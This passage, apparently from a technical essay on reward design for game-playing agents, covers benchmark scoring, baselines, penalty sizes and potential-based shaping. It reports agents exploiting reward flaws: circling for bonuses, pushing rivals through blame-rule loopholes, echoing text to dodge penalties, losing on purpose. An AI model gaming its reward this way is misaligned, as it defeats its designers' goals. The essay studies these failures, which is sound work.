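Suppose a human player divides their time equally between two squares that are ten squares apart, and an agent spends all its time in one of them. Matching the human would mean moving half of the agent's time ten squares, so the distance is 5. If the human's two squares were next to each other, the distance would be only 0.5. Comparing the grids one square at a time would give the same answer in both cases, even though the agent missed a distant part of the map only in the first.

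| | Distance from public-server players | Distance from the strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Agent before fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.533 |
| Agent after fine-tuning | 0.941 | 0.349 |
| Built-in bot | 0.624 | 0.643 |

Each version of the agent moved most like the people whose recordings it had learned from last. But the two sets of human recordings were about 0.97 apart, further than either was from the built-in bot. A small distance therefore means that an agent moves like a particular group of people, and there is no single human pattern to match. After fine-tuning, the agent was further from the public-server players than the built-in bot was.

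The measure can also miss passive play. It ignores the order of visits, so an agent that sits in each of 20 places for five minutes has the same distribution as one that keeps running between them. An agent that copies players who camp will also score well. Pearce and Zhu had removed periods of immobility from the public-server recordings, so those recordings understate how long people stand and wait. A simpler statistic, such as the longest time an agent spends within a few metres of one spot, might detect camping better.

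### Taking a blended score apart

Some benchmarks combine several measures into a single score instead of reporting them side by side. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues did this in ROAR, the shooter in which language models compete to be the last survivor. Four players start with 100 health points in an arena 100 metres across. A toxic zone closes in from the edges and covers the whole arena within five minutes, so nobody can hide for ever. The score for each player is

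0.75 × (opponents defeated / 3) + 0.25 × (time survived / length of the match)

Each kill adds 0.25 to the score, as much as surviving the whole match. Being the last survivor adds nothing more, even though it is the stated objective. A player who wins by hiding and kills nobody therefore scores 0.25, while a player who makes one kill and dies one minute into a five-minute match scores 0.30.

The formula is public, so a reader who has the number of kills can work out where a score came from. Wang and colleagues report kills for a tournament between four open models, a simple rule-based bot and a random policy. The table shows results from games that advanced every 250 milliseconds without waiting for the players.

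| Player | Score | Average kills | Points from kills | Points left for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Rule-based bot | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Random policy | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The split is approximate because the average kills also include games in a two-against-two level, but survival supplied about half of the best models' points and most of the rule-based bot's. Gemma-4 E4B, a small model, averaged zero kills at every game speed in this tournament, so its scores of 0.12 to 0.14, which varied with speed, came entirely from the time it survived.

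The score can also hide a change in how a model plays. When Wang and colleagues shortened the game's time step from 250 to 40 milliseconds, GPT-5.4's score in their main tournament fell only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33, but its shooting accuracy, measured over all of ROAR's levels, fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The model took about a second and a half to answer, so its targets had usually moved by then. Two of its four possible opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, were even slower, which partly concealed the problem because the score depends on beating opponents.

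The weakest models scored slightly higher at the faster speeds. Qwen-3.5 9B rose from 0.09, when the game waited for every player to decide, to 0.12 at 40 milliseconds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, fell from 0.82 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small models scored higher because their stronger opponents had become less dangerous, not because the small models had improved.

### Random and idle baselines

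A random baseline shows how much of a score an agent can get without any skill. Gemma-4 E4B scores 0.12 out of 1, and a random policy scores 0.09 to 0.12 in the same tournament. The difference is no larger than the standard errors, so Gemma-4 E4B's score is no evidence that it can play the competitive level at all.

Researchers can build the baseline into the score:

adjusted score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

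With the rule-based bot as the reference, Gemma-4 E4B scores 0.06 at 250 milliseconds, the bot scores 1 and Qwen-3.5 27B scores 1.6. These numbers are easier to interpret than the raw scores of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.40, but dividing by a small gap between two noisy scores magnifies their errors.

The baseline has to face the same opponents as the agent. When the game waited for every player, Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.12 in the tournament with the random policy but 0.07 in the main tournament, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 played only in the main tournament, so its scores of 0.18 to 0.21 can't be compared directly with the random policy's 0.09 to 0.12.

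Random baselines are as useful for companion measures. On the levels where players collect coins, automatic turrets lock on to them, turn and fire. Wang and colleagues report the share of lock-ons that end in a hit, so an agent can't improve the figure by meeting fewer turrets. A random policy is hit on about 85% of lock-ons and the rule-based bot on 28%. At the fastest speed, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were hit on 88% and 89%, so they dodged no better than a player pressing keys at random. Players on these levels work together or alone, so differences between opponents don't distort the comparison.

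An idle baseline is an agent that does nothing, so its score comes entirely from the rules and from what other players do. A random agent's score also depends on its own movement, which can carry it into danger or out of it. An idle baseline is especially informative in games such as Pommerman, where a passive player can win because its opponents blow themselves up.

An idle baseline would be informative in ROAR too, because a player does nothing whenever its model has not yet produced a new action. At the fastest speed, Gemma-4 31B supplied a new action on only 11% of the game's steps and was idle for the rest. The toxic zone starts 70 metres from the centre, closes at 0.245 metres a second and takes about 35 health points a second, so an idle player 40 metres from the centre would die after about 125 seconds if nobody shot it first. Gemma-4 E4B survived for 120 to 126 seconds on average.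 The match could be a coincidence, since it depends on where players start and who finds them, but it shows why survival time should be compared with an idle baseline before anyone interprets it as caution or skill.

### Ratings for human players

People who rate human players have been adding context to K/D for longer. HLTV, a site that covers professional Counter-Strike, launched its first rating in 2010 to improve on K/D, according to Dust2.in's *Rating 1.0 dates all the way back to 2010*. Its current system, Rating 3.0, dates from August 2025. Dust2.us' *HLTV launches Rating 3.0* describes the main addition, Round Swing, which measures how much each kill changes a team's chance of winning the round, given the map, the side and both teams' equipment. HLTV divides the credit among the players who contributed, including one who blinded the victim with a flash grenade. It also adjusts kills,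 damage and survival for equipment, because only 44.7% of duels are between similarly equipped players. An easy kill therefore counts for less than a hard one, whereas K/D counts them equally. An earlier version had already reduced the reward for surviving a lost round, according to Liquipedia, which gives players less reason to hide once they can't win the round. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and two months after the launch HLTV cut Round Swing from 40% to 33% of the rating and raised kills from 12% to 25%, according to Dust2.us' *HLTV releases update for Rating 3.0*. In November 2026 it added statistics for players' roles and filters for equipment, so readers can now compare players who do similar jobs with similar resources (Kicevski, 2026, *HLTV Is Expanding Counter-Strike 2 Player Stats Beyond Individual Performance*).

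## Penalties and how large to make them

A penalty takes points away from an agent when something happens that its designers want less of, such as a death, a collision or a wasted shot. The agent will still take a risk if the expected gain is larger than the penalty, so the size of the penalty determines which fights, shots and other risks are worth taking. A small enough penalty won't change what the agent does, but one that is too large can stop it from doing things it has to do to win.

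### Arnold's ammunition penalty

Lample and Chaplot penalized an early version of Arnold for using ammunition because it fired constantly. The agent kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large.

That version couldn't reliably detect enemies, and no penalty in between would have worked for an agent that can't detect them at all. Suppose an enemy is in view 20% of the time, and a shot earns 0.1 points on average when an enemy is in view and nothing otherwise. The agent can't tell these situations apart, so the expected value of firing before the penalty is always 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points. The agent does best by always firing if the penalty is 0.01 per shot and by never firing if it is 0.03, so changing the penalty can only switch firing on or off.

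For an agent that can see enemies, firing is worth an average of 0.1 points with an enemy in view and 0 without. Any penalty between those values stops the wasted shots and keeps the useful ones. Detection doesn't have to be perfect. After its extra training, Arnold's network detected enemies with 90% accuracy. If it is equally accurate with and without an enemy in view, an enemy is there 69% of the time when the network detects one and about 3% of the time when it doesn't. Firing is then worth an average of 0.069 points when the network detects an enemy and 0.003 when it doesn't, and any penalty between those two values works.

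Arnold's final fighting network still lost reward for shooting, so better detection made the penalty usable rather than unnecessary.

A later experiment also suggests that knowing when an enemy is visible matters more than small changes to the reward. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) started with a standard learning agent that earned points for killing monsters in Doom. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for each hit or pickup helped only a little. Using one network when an enemy was visible and another the rest of the time helped most, raising the average score from less than one to about three. The experiment tested small bonuses rather than penalties, but a small penalty has the same limitation if the agent can't tell when it applies.

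### What a shot costs in a long fight

Pearce and Zhu's weights for Counter-Strike are 1 point for a kill, −0.5 for a death and −0.02 for each step spent shooting. These weights didn't determine how their own agent played, but we can use them to work out how an agent trained on them should behave.

Suppose a fight takes n shooting steps, and the agent wins with probability p and dies otherwise. The fight is worth

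p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.02n

points on average, which is above zero only when

p > (0.5 + 0.02n)/1.5

The agent made 16 decisions a second, so the steps convert to firing time as follows.

| Shooting steps | Firing time | Lowest chance of winning worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.6 seconds | 0.47 |
| 25 | 1.6 seconds | 0.67 |
| 50 | 3.1 seconds | None |

With no penalty for shooting, the threshold is the usual w/(1 + w), with a death penalty of w = 0.5. After 50 steps of firing, the shooting penalty adds up to a whole point, so even a certain kill only breaks even. Although 0.02 per step is small compared with the reward for a kill, it rules out every fight that needs more than about three seconds of firing.

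The agent could respond by aiming before it fires, which is presumably what the designer wants. It could also fight only at close range, where kills take fewer shots, or leave alone opponents who are hard to hit.

An untrained agent loses much more to the penalty per kill than a trained one. If it needs 100 shooting steps for each kill, it loses 2 points in shot penalties to gain 1, so it scores better by not shooting, and then it can't practise. A penalty that suits a trained agent may therefore stop an untrained one from learning to shoot. Designers could start with a smaller penalty and raise it as the agent's aim improves.

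### Common penalties and their side effects

Each of the usual penalties discourages a real fault, and each can produce a new one.

| Penalty | What it discourages | Fault it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Firing rockets at nearby walls | Never using the dangerous weapon |
| Lost health | Careless exposure to enemy fire | Staying at long range or away from the objective |
| Death | Fights the agent will probably lose | Refusing even fights, or hiding |
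| Elapsed time | Stalling | Rushing, or losing on purpose to end the match |
| Inactivity | Standing still | Running in circles, or leaving a good position |

**Suicide.** If the penalty for a suicide equals the reward for s kills, a rocket is worth firing only when its chance of killing an opponent is more than s times its chance of killing the agent. The earlier close-range rocket, with a 60% chance of a kill and a 50% chance of suicide, stops being worthwhile when s reaches 1.2. A safer shot, with the same chance of a kill but a 10% chance of suicide, remains worthwhile until s reaches 6. A moderate penalty can therefore remove reckless shots and keep ordinary ones, if the agent can tell them apart. A beginner rarely kills anyone with a rocket, so almost any penalty gives it a reason not to fire. Pommerman agents stopped placing bombs for much the same reason.

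A penalty for lost health gives the agent feedback after every hit, long before it dies. Arnold's fighting network had no separate penalty for deaths caused by opponents, so these deaths reduced its reward only through the health it lost.

Penalizing both lost health and death makes the total penalty for dying larger than either penalty alone. Suppose an agent with 100 health points gains 1 point of reward for a kill, and loses 0.5 for a death and 0.01 for each health point lost. Dying from full health then loses it 1.5 points. If it also loses 50 health points in a typical win, that win is worth only 0.5, and the agent should fight only when its chance of winning is above 75%. With the death penalty alone, the threshold would be 33%.

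Arnold's fighting network was also rewarded for healing. If the reward for picking up a health pack is larger than the penalty for the damage it heals, an agent can gain reward by getting hurt and healing over and over.

**Death.** A fixed death penalty is the same whether an agent dies while holding a zone long enough for its team to win or dies walking into enemy fire for nothing. In a game with an objective, a large death penalty can therefore discourage the risks that win matches, unless the reward for the objective is large enough to make them worth taking.

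**Elapsed time.** A penalty for each step gives an agent a reason to finish, but it can also give a losing agent a reason to lose quickly. Suppose the penalty is c for each step and W for a loss, and the discount factor is γ. Over an endless match, the discounted step penalties add up to c/(1 − γ). If this total is more than W, an agent that is certain to lose should lose at once. If it is less, the agent should still delay the loss for as long as possible, although it gains less from the delay than it would without the step penalty.

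A time penalty can also help an agent learn. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) used a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent lost a point for every step before it reached the goal, so every step gave it something to learn from, and finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty.

The same idea failed in a racing game. According to the *Peer Review File* for a paper on the racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent trained with only a constant penalty per step didn't learn to complete the track. An agent rarely finishes a lap early in training, so it probably received about the same total penalty whether it drove well or badly.

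**Inactivity.** Arnold's navigation network received a small reward for distance covered, the opposite of an inactivity penalty. Lample and Chaplot found this very helpful because the agent explored the map faster and avoided turning in circles. But distance covered, like average speed, doesn't distinguish new ground from ground the agent has already visited.

A reward of 0.01 points for each step spent moving makes moving 0.01 points better than standing still, and so does a penalty of 0.01 points for each step spent standing still. The two differ when an agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts, because the agent can collect more of the reward by staying alive longer, while the penalty gives it no such incentive. Either can also lead an agent to leave a doorway it should guard.

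### Penalties that produce fighting styles

Designers can also use penalties to give agents different styles. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for duels in the online game Blade & Soul, where each player tries to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. All the agents earned 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat. They also gained points for damaging the opponent and lost points for taking damage, with each player's full health worth 10. The researchers created three styles by using penalties for time and for distance from the opponent, along with different weights on health.

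| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average match length | 66.6 seconds | 91.7 seconds | 179.9 seconds |
| Wins against a baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins–losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The styles were very different. The defensive agent's matches lasted almost exactly the full three minutes on average, so nearly all of them must have run out of time. Under its health weights, it had to take 1.5 health points from its opponent for each one it lost to break even, so an equal exchange of blows gave it a net penalty.

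The time penalty was small compared with the reward for winning. At the agents' discount factor of 0.995, the aggressive agent's time penalties would total only 0.008/0.005 = 1.6 points even in an endless match. A defeat carried a penalty of 10 points, so the agent had no reason to lose on purpose. For an agent sure of winning, the time penalty raised the benefit of winning sooner by only 16%. The distance penalty may have done more to shorten matches, because it kept the aggressive agent close to its opponent. The researchers changed both penalties together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

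The best style depended on the opponent. Each style played 1,000 games against a baseline agent with no style rewards, and the aggressive agent had the lowest win rate. Against professional players, it did much better than the other two. Interviews with the professionals suggested that this was partly because human players often need breaks between exchanges, and the aggressive agent didn't allow any.

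The results against professionals come from few games, and the aggressive agent played ten of its 12 against the same two people. The wins over the baseline also aren't clear evidence that the penalties helped, because the three styles trained against one another while the baseline trained only against its own earlier versions.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy shows in more detail what happens when penalties are too weak or too strong. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes training the agent to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation driving game. Sophy had to beat expert drivers without breaking the rules of racing etiquette. Human referees, called stewards, enforce these rules by judging each incident in context. Sophy could detect that it had touched another car, but not who was to blame.

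Its main reward was for progress along the track. It also earned a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and lost the same amount when they gained ground on it, so it couldn't profit by letting a rival pass and then overtaking again. These were the main penalties for leaving the track and for contact:

| Penalty | When it applied | How its size varied |
|---|---|---|
| Off course | At least three tyres out of bounds | With time off course and the square of speed |
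| Wall | Contact with a wall | With contact time and the square of speed |
| Any collision | Any contact with another car, whoever caused it | Fixed |
| Rear end | Hitting a car in front | With the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Contact that was probably Sophy's fault | Fixed |

A fast car can gain a lot by cutting a corner, so the team based the penalty on the square of the car's speed. A tenth of a second off course then brought four times the penalty at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h. The squared penalty would have become enormous on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans race, so the team made it proportional to speed there and doubled it in two tight sequences of bends where corners were easy to cut. Very large penalties also made training unstable, so the team limited how much those penalties could change the network that estimated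 future rewards.

The off-course penalty made agents stay in bounds more often and drive slightly faster. In solo laps on another track, agents trained with it stayed in bounds on 98% of laps and averaged 114.47 seconds, compared with 90% and 115.07 seconds for agents trained without it.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early agents that were penalized for every collision and sometimes braked needlessly near other cars or gave way when a car approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone else to pass and then drove alone. Racing near other cars always carries some risk of collision, including from other drivers' mistakes, while an agent on an empty track can still earn reward for progress.

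The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They didn't have enough labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without being penalised. About a week before Sophy's first public race, in July 2021, test agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The testers warned that this would get the agents disqualified.

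The team solved this by combining a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for the worst kinds. The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to all contact. The larger penalties could be severe without making the agent stay away from traffic, because it could avoid them by driving properly. On the Sarthe track, raising the penalty for any collision had produced "very timid" driving, so the team added the unsporting-collision penalty there. It applied when Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without being hit from behind.

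Wurman and colleagues also trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties. These agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

Sophy's etiquette was good enough to race but not perfect. In July 2021, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, while the human drivers received one infraction and won the event by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the Sarthe race that day, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

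The final agent still lost points for every collision, but it no longer avoided other cars as the early agents had. Sony AI attributes this to better driving in traffic and better training opponents. Suppose overtaking is worth 1 point and a beginner crashes in 20% of attempts. Overtaking is then worthwhile only if the penalty for a crash is below 5 points. If practice reduces the risk to 4%, overtaking is worthwhile with any penalty below 25 points. A fixed penalty therefore discourages a skilled agent less than a beginner. K/D has the opposite effect, because the number of kills needed to offset a death rises as the agent improves.

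### How designers choose the weights

Sophy's team tuned the reward weights by hand for each track and judged agents on several measures. They saved thousands of policies during training and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course. The team ran the remaining policies through driving tests and raced them against one another. A committee reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers then raced the finalists. This process still didn't produce a single policy for the whole Sarthe race, where the crowded start caused frequent bumping, so in October Sophy used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

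The researchers argued in their reply to reviewers that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship has no precise definition and people drive differently from the agents used in training. Their argument seems right for the hand-written blame rules, whose loopholes became obvious only when people watched or raced the agents.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, in which the agent sees the track through a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each unit of progress and 3 for each unit gained on a nearby car. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, the penalty weights work out to a loss of about 10 points for each metre driven out of bounds and 20 for each metre in contact with a barrier.

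An agent loses 6 points for touching another car, plus half the square of the difference in speed. It earns the 6 points back by gaining two metres on that car, so a gentle push could still raise its score if it gained more than that. In a collision at a speed difference of 10 metres a second, it loses another 50 points, which makes hard contact much less worthwhile.

Language models can now write such reward functions, including the weights. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for rewards that would make an agent win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The system trained agents on several candidate rewards, used another model to pick the best agent, and then asked for improved rewards over four rounds. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off course or in contact with other cars than the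 worst of five Sophy agents.

When a person gave written feedback after each round, all ten runs produced valid agents, and three of those agents finished higher than Sophy on average. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of the ten runs did. The other seven probably drove too aggressively or left the track too often.

Choosing the weights seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match those of one of the best rewards, the rewards became almost identical. So GPT-4o had kept choosing similar things to reward and penalise, and had mainly varied how much each one counted. The researchers describe choosing the weights as an open problem.

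Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says that Sophy's reward took years of repeated adjustment. It also describes a way to change a trained agent's style, for example to make it more cautious, with as few as 100 laps of new data, compared with 80,000 for an earlier method. Designers could use this to correct a style that the original penalties got slightly wrong, without retraining the agent.

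### Recent tests of penalty size

Penalties cause similar problems in language models, although the recent tests did not use competitive games. *RLNVR* (2025) penalized a text-writing model separately for copying, repetition, lack of variety, suspicious patterns and empty answers. Together, these penalties could outweigh the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model learned to echo simple text because this was the safest option. *RLNVR* then cut the penalties by 60–75%, and it recommends keeping the largest possible total below half of a typical positive reward. That rule is a reasonable starting point, but the reduced penalties in *RLNVR* could still total 0.85, well above that limit.

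*RLVP* (2026) tested a penalty with no reward for completing the task. The agent's success rate fell to zero in every training run, while versions without a penalty continued to make progress. An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so it needs some other reason to act. Adding a penalty to the task reward still didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules. The researchers also had to reward the correct behaviour and show the agent a few examples of it at the start.

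Sometimes making a penalty larger has almost no effect. *TAP* (2026) examined agents that should check for danger before acting. It used GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth earns that reward minus a penalty, the eighth's adjusted score is about −2.65 and the others' are about 0.38, whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000.

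When nothing goes wrong in a group, no attempt is penalized, and attempts that check first score slightly below attempts that act immediately, so training continues to discourage checking. In the experiments, most risky episodes still ended in a violation with a larger penalty. Even where violations fell, the agents didn't check more often. The proposed alternative gives more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing policies. Anyone training a game-playing model with GRPO could run into the same problem when raising the penalty for a rare event, such as an in-game suicide.

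## Shaped rewards that keep winning as the goal

A bonus for moving towards a goal can help an agent learn, but the agent can sometimes earn more reward from the bonus than from reaching the goal. Designers can prevent this by subtracting the bonus when the agent loses the progress that earned it. They can also phase bonuses out during training, or adjust them according to how often the agent wins.

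### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a similar failure in robot soccer. The designers had rewarded a player for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and the player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

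Ng, Harada and Russell also found a way to prevent these loops, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains in a lecture on their paper. The designer gives every state of the game a number called its potential, Φ (phi), which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

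where γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose three states, A, B and C, have potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and γ is 0.9. An agent that goes around them in a loop receives these rewards:

| Move | Extra reward | Value at the start of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 7.2 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −16.2 |
| Whole lap | | 0 |

If the designer rewarded only the two forward moves, each lap would earn 16.2 points and the agent could repeat it forever. Without the γ in the formula, the three rewards would be 10, 10 and −20, and the lap would be worth 2.8 points, because the penalty comes after the bonuses and is discounted more.

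### Why the best policy stays the same

Over a whole game, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, so

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping therefore passes Skalse and colleagues' strict test for an unhackable reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

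In a game that ends after T steps, the sum also leaves γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state. Designers can remove this term by setting the potential to zero when the game ends. For example, if the potential is the number of kills so far, an agent gets credit as soon as it kills someone but loses all of it at the end of the match. Without that final deduction, the agent would keep the extra reward and could again pursue kills at the expense of winning.

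The ideal potential of a state is the return the agent could expect from there with the best play. Designers don't know this return in advance, so they have to estimate it. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's tests, an agent crossed a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a shooter, the potential could be a team's estimated chance of winning, and HLTV's Round Swing statistic already measures changes in this chance for human players.

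The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and an agent may still fail to learn that policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) explains that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero, which gives the agent a first guess that experience can correct. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that this shaping led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary bonuses, but was much less sensitive to bonus size.

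The guarantee also requires the bonuses to follow the formula. Nair and Karim cite the guarantee, but they rewarded their combat squad at every step for being in a good position, rather than for improving its position. The guarantee therefore didn't apply, and the squad could keep collecting its retreat bonus without fighting.

### Shaping with several players

In a game with several players, the best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. If the other players' policies stay fixed, shaping changes a player's return by −Φ(s₀) whichever policy it chooses, so its best response stays the same.

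A game can have several equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents. The first agent chose between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. In the risky branch, both agents chose between two actions, earning 10 points if they matched and losing 10 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random there would average zero, so early in training the safe branch looked better.

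Without shaping, the agents learned to match about 72% of the time. They always learned to match when the potential favoured matching, but when it favoured mismatching they never did and settled on the safe branch. The misleading potential couldn't make them settle on mismatching because that isn't an equilibrium. An ordinary bonus of 30 points for mismatching did make them settle on it, because the bonus turned a loss of 10 into a gain of 20.

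If two camping agents are in equilibrium under a game's scoring, potential-based shaping can't change that. It can only make them more likely to find a more active equilibrium, if there is one. Shaping can also encourage a style of teamwork. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used it in KeepAway, a robot-soccer exercise, to encourage players to keep their distance from teammates and take on particular roles.

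### OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base, called the ancient. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, but without the guarantee. These were some of its weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
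|---|---|---|
| Winning | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Damaging the ancient from full health to zero | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one experience point | +0.002 | The hero |
| Healing from zero to full health | +2 | The hero |
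| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

The agent still gains reward overall from a kill, even though the kill itself has a negative reward. A kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn a lot of reward, so Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 to reduce the total. If a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience points, for example, the agent receives a reward of 2.4 for them, which leaves 1.8 after the subtraction. A designer who looked only at the reward assigned to kills would misjudge what the agent gains from fighting.

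The health reward works much like a potential. An agent loses reward when its hero is damaged and regains it when the hero heals, so it can't gain reward by repeating the cycle. Health also counts for more when a hero has little left. By the paper's formula, losing the first quarter of full health subtracts about 0.25 points, while losing the last quarter subtracts about 0.93. Gold doesn't work this way, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold. This is one reason the guarantee doesn't apply.

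A barracks earns more than a win, which resembles the microRTS reward that paid more for a combat unit than for winning. But a team can't keep destroying the same barracks, and doing so helps it win. Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the one for the result by

0.6^(minutes played / 10)

Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, so without this factor the large rewards late in the game would have dominated learning. The factor also makes winning more valuable relative to other rewards over time. After 45 minutes, a barracks is worth only 0.6 points, while a win is still worth 5.

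The next adjustment subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own:

adjusted reward = hero's reward − average reward of the five opponents

If each team's reward has the opposing team's reward subtracted from it, neither team gains anything when both gather gold at the same rate. Subtraction would also cancel a bonus that both sides earned by running away from each other. The resulting reward still isn't equivalent to winning, since a team can gather more gold than its opponents and lose.

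Finally, the reward included a setting called team spirit, τ (tau), which controlled how much heroes shared:

final reward = (1 − τ) × hero's reward + τ × team's average reward

If one hero earns a point and its four teammates earn nothing, the hero keeps the whole point when τ is 0. When τ is 0.5, the hero keeps 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. When τ is 1, all five get 0.2. Full sharing removes the incentive to leave dangerous work to a teammate, a problem in the King of the Hill reward, but it makes it harder for each agent to tell which of its own actions helped. In small experiments, no sharing worked best at the start of training, but τ values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best later.

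They chose most of the weights once, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They added a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map, because all five heroes had been staying together and giving up resources elsewhere. In a later test, the penalty made little difference.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, or 99.0% excluding games that human players abandoned. So an imperfect shaped reward can produce an agent that is very good at winning, at least with enormous amounts of training. The result doesn't show which parts of the reward were necessary.

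### Bonuses that fade out

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. An untrained body can't even stand up, so it almost never wins by chance. The researchers first rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving, then gradually replaced those bonuses with a reward for the result:

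rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R, with R paid only on the last step

Here sₜ is the bonus for basic skills at step t, R is the reward for the result, and αₜ falls steadily from 1 to 0. The bonuses usually lasted only 10–15% of training.

The researchers compared these agents with others that kept the bonuses throughout training alongside the reward for the result. In sumo and penalty kicks, the agents with fading bonuses won clearly more often. With permanent bonuses, the sumo wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

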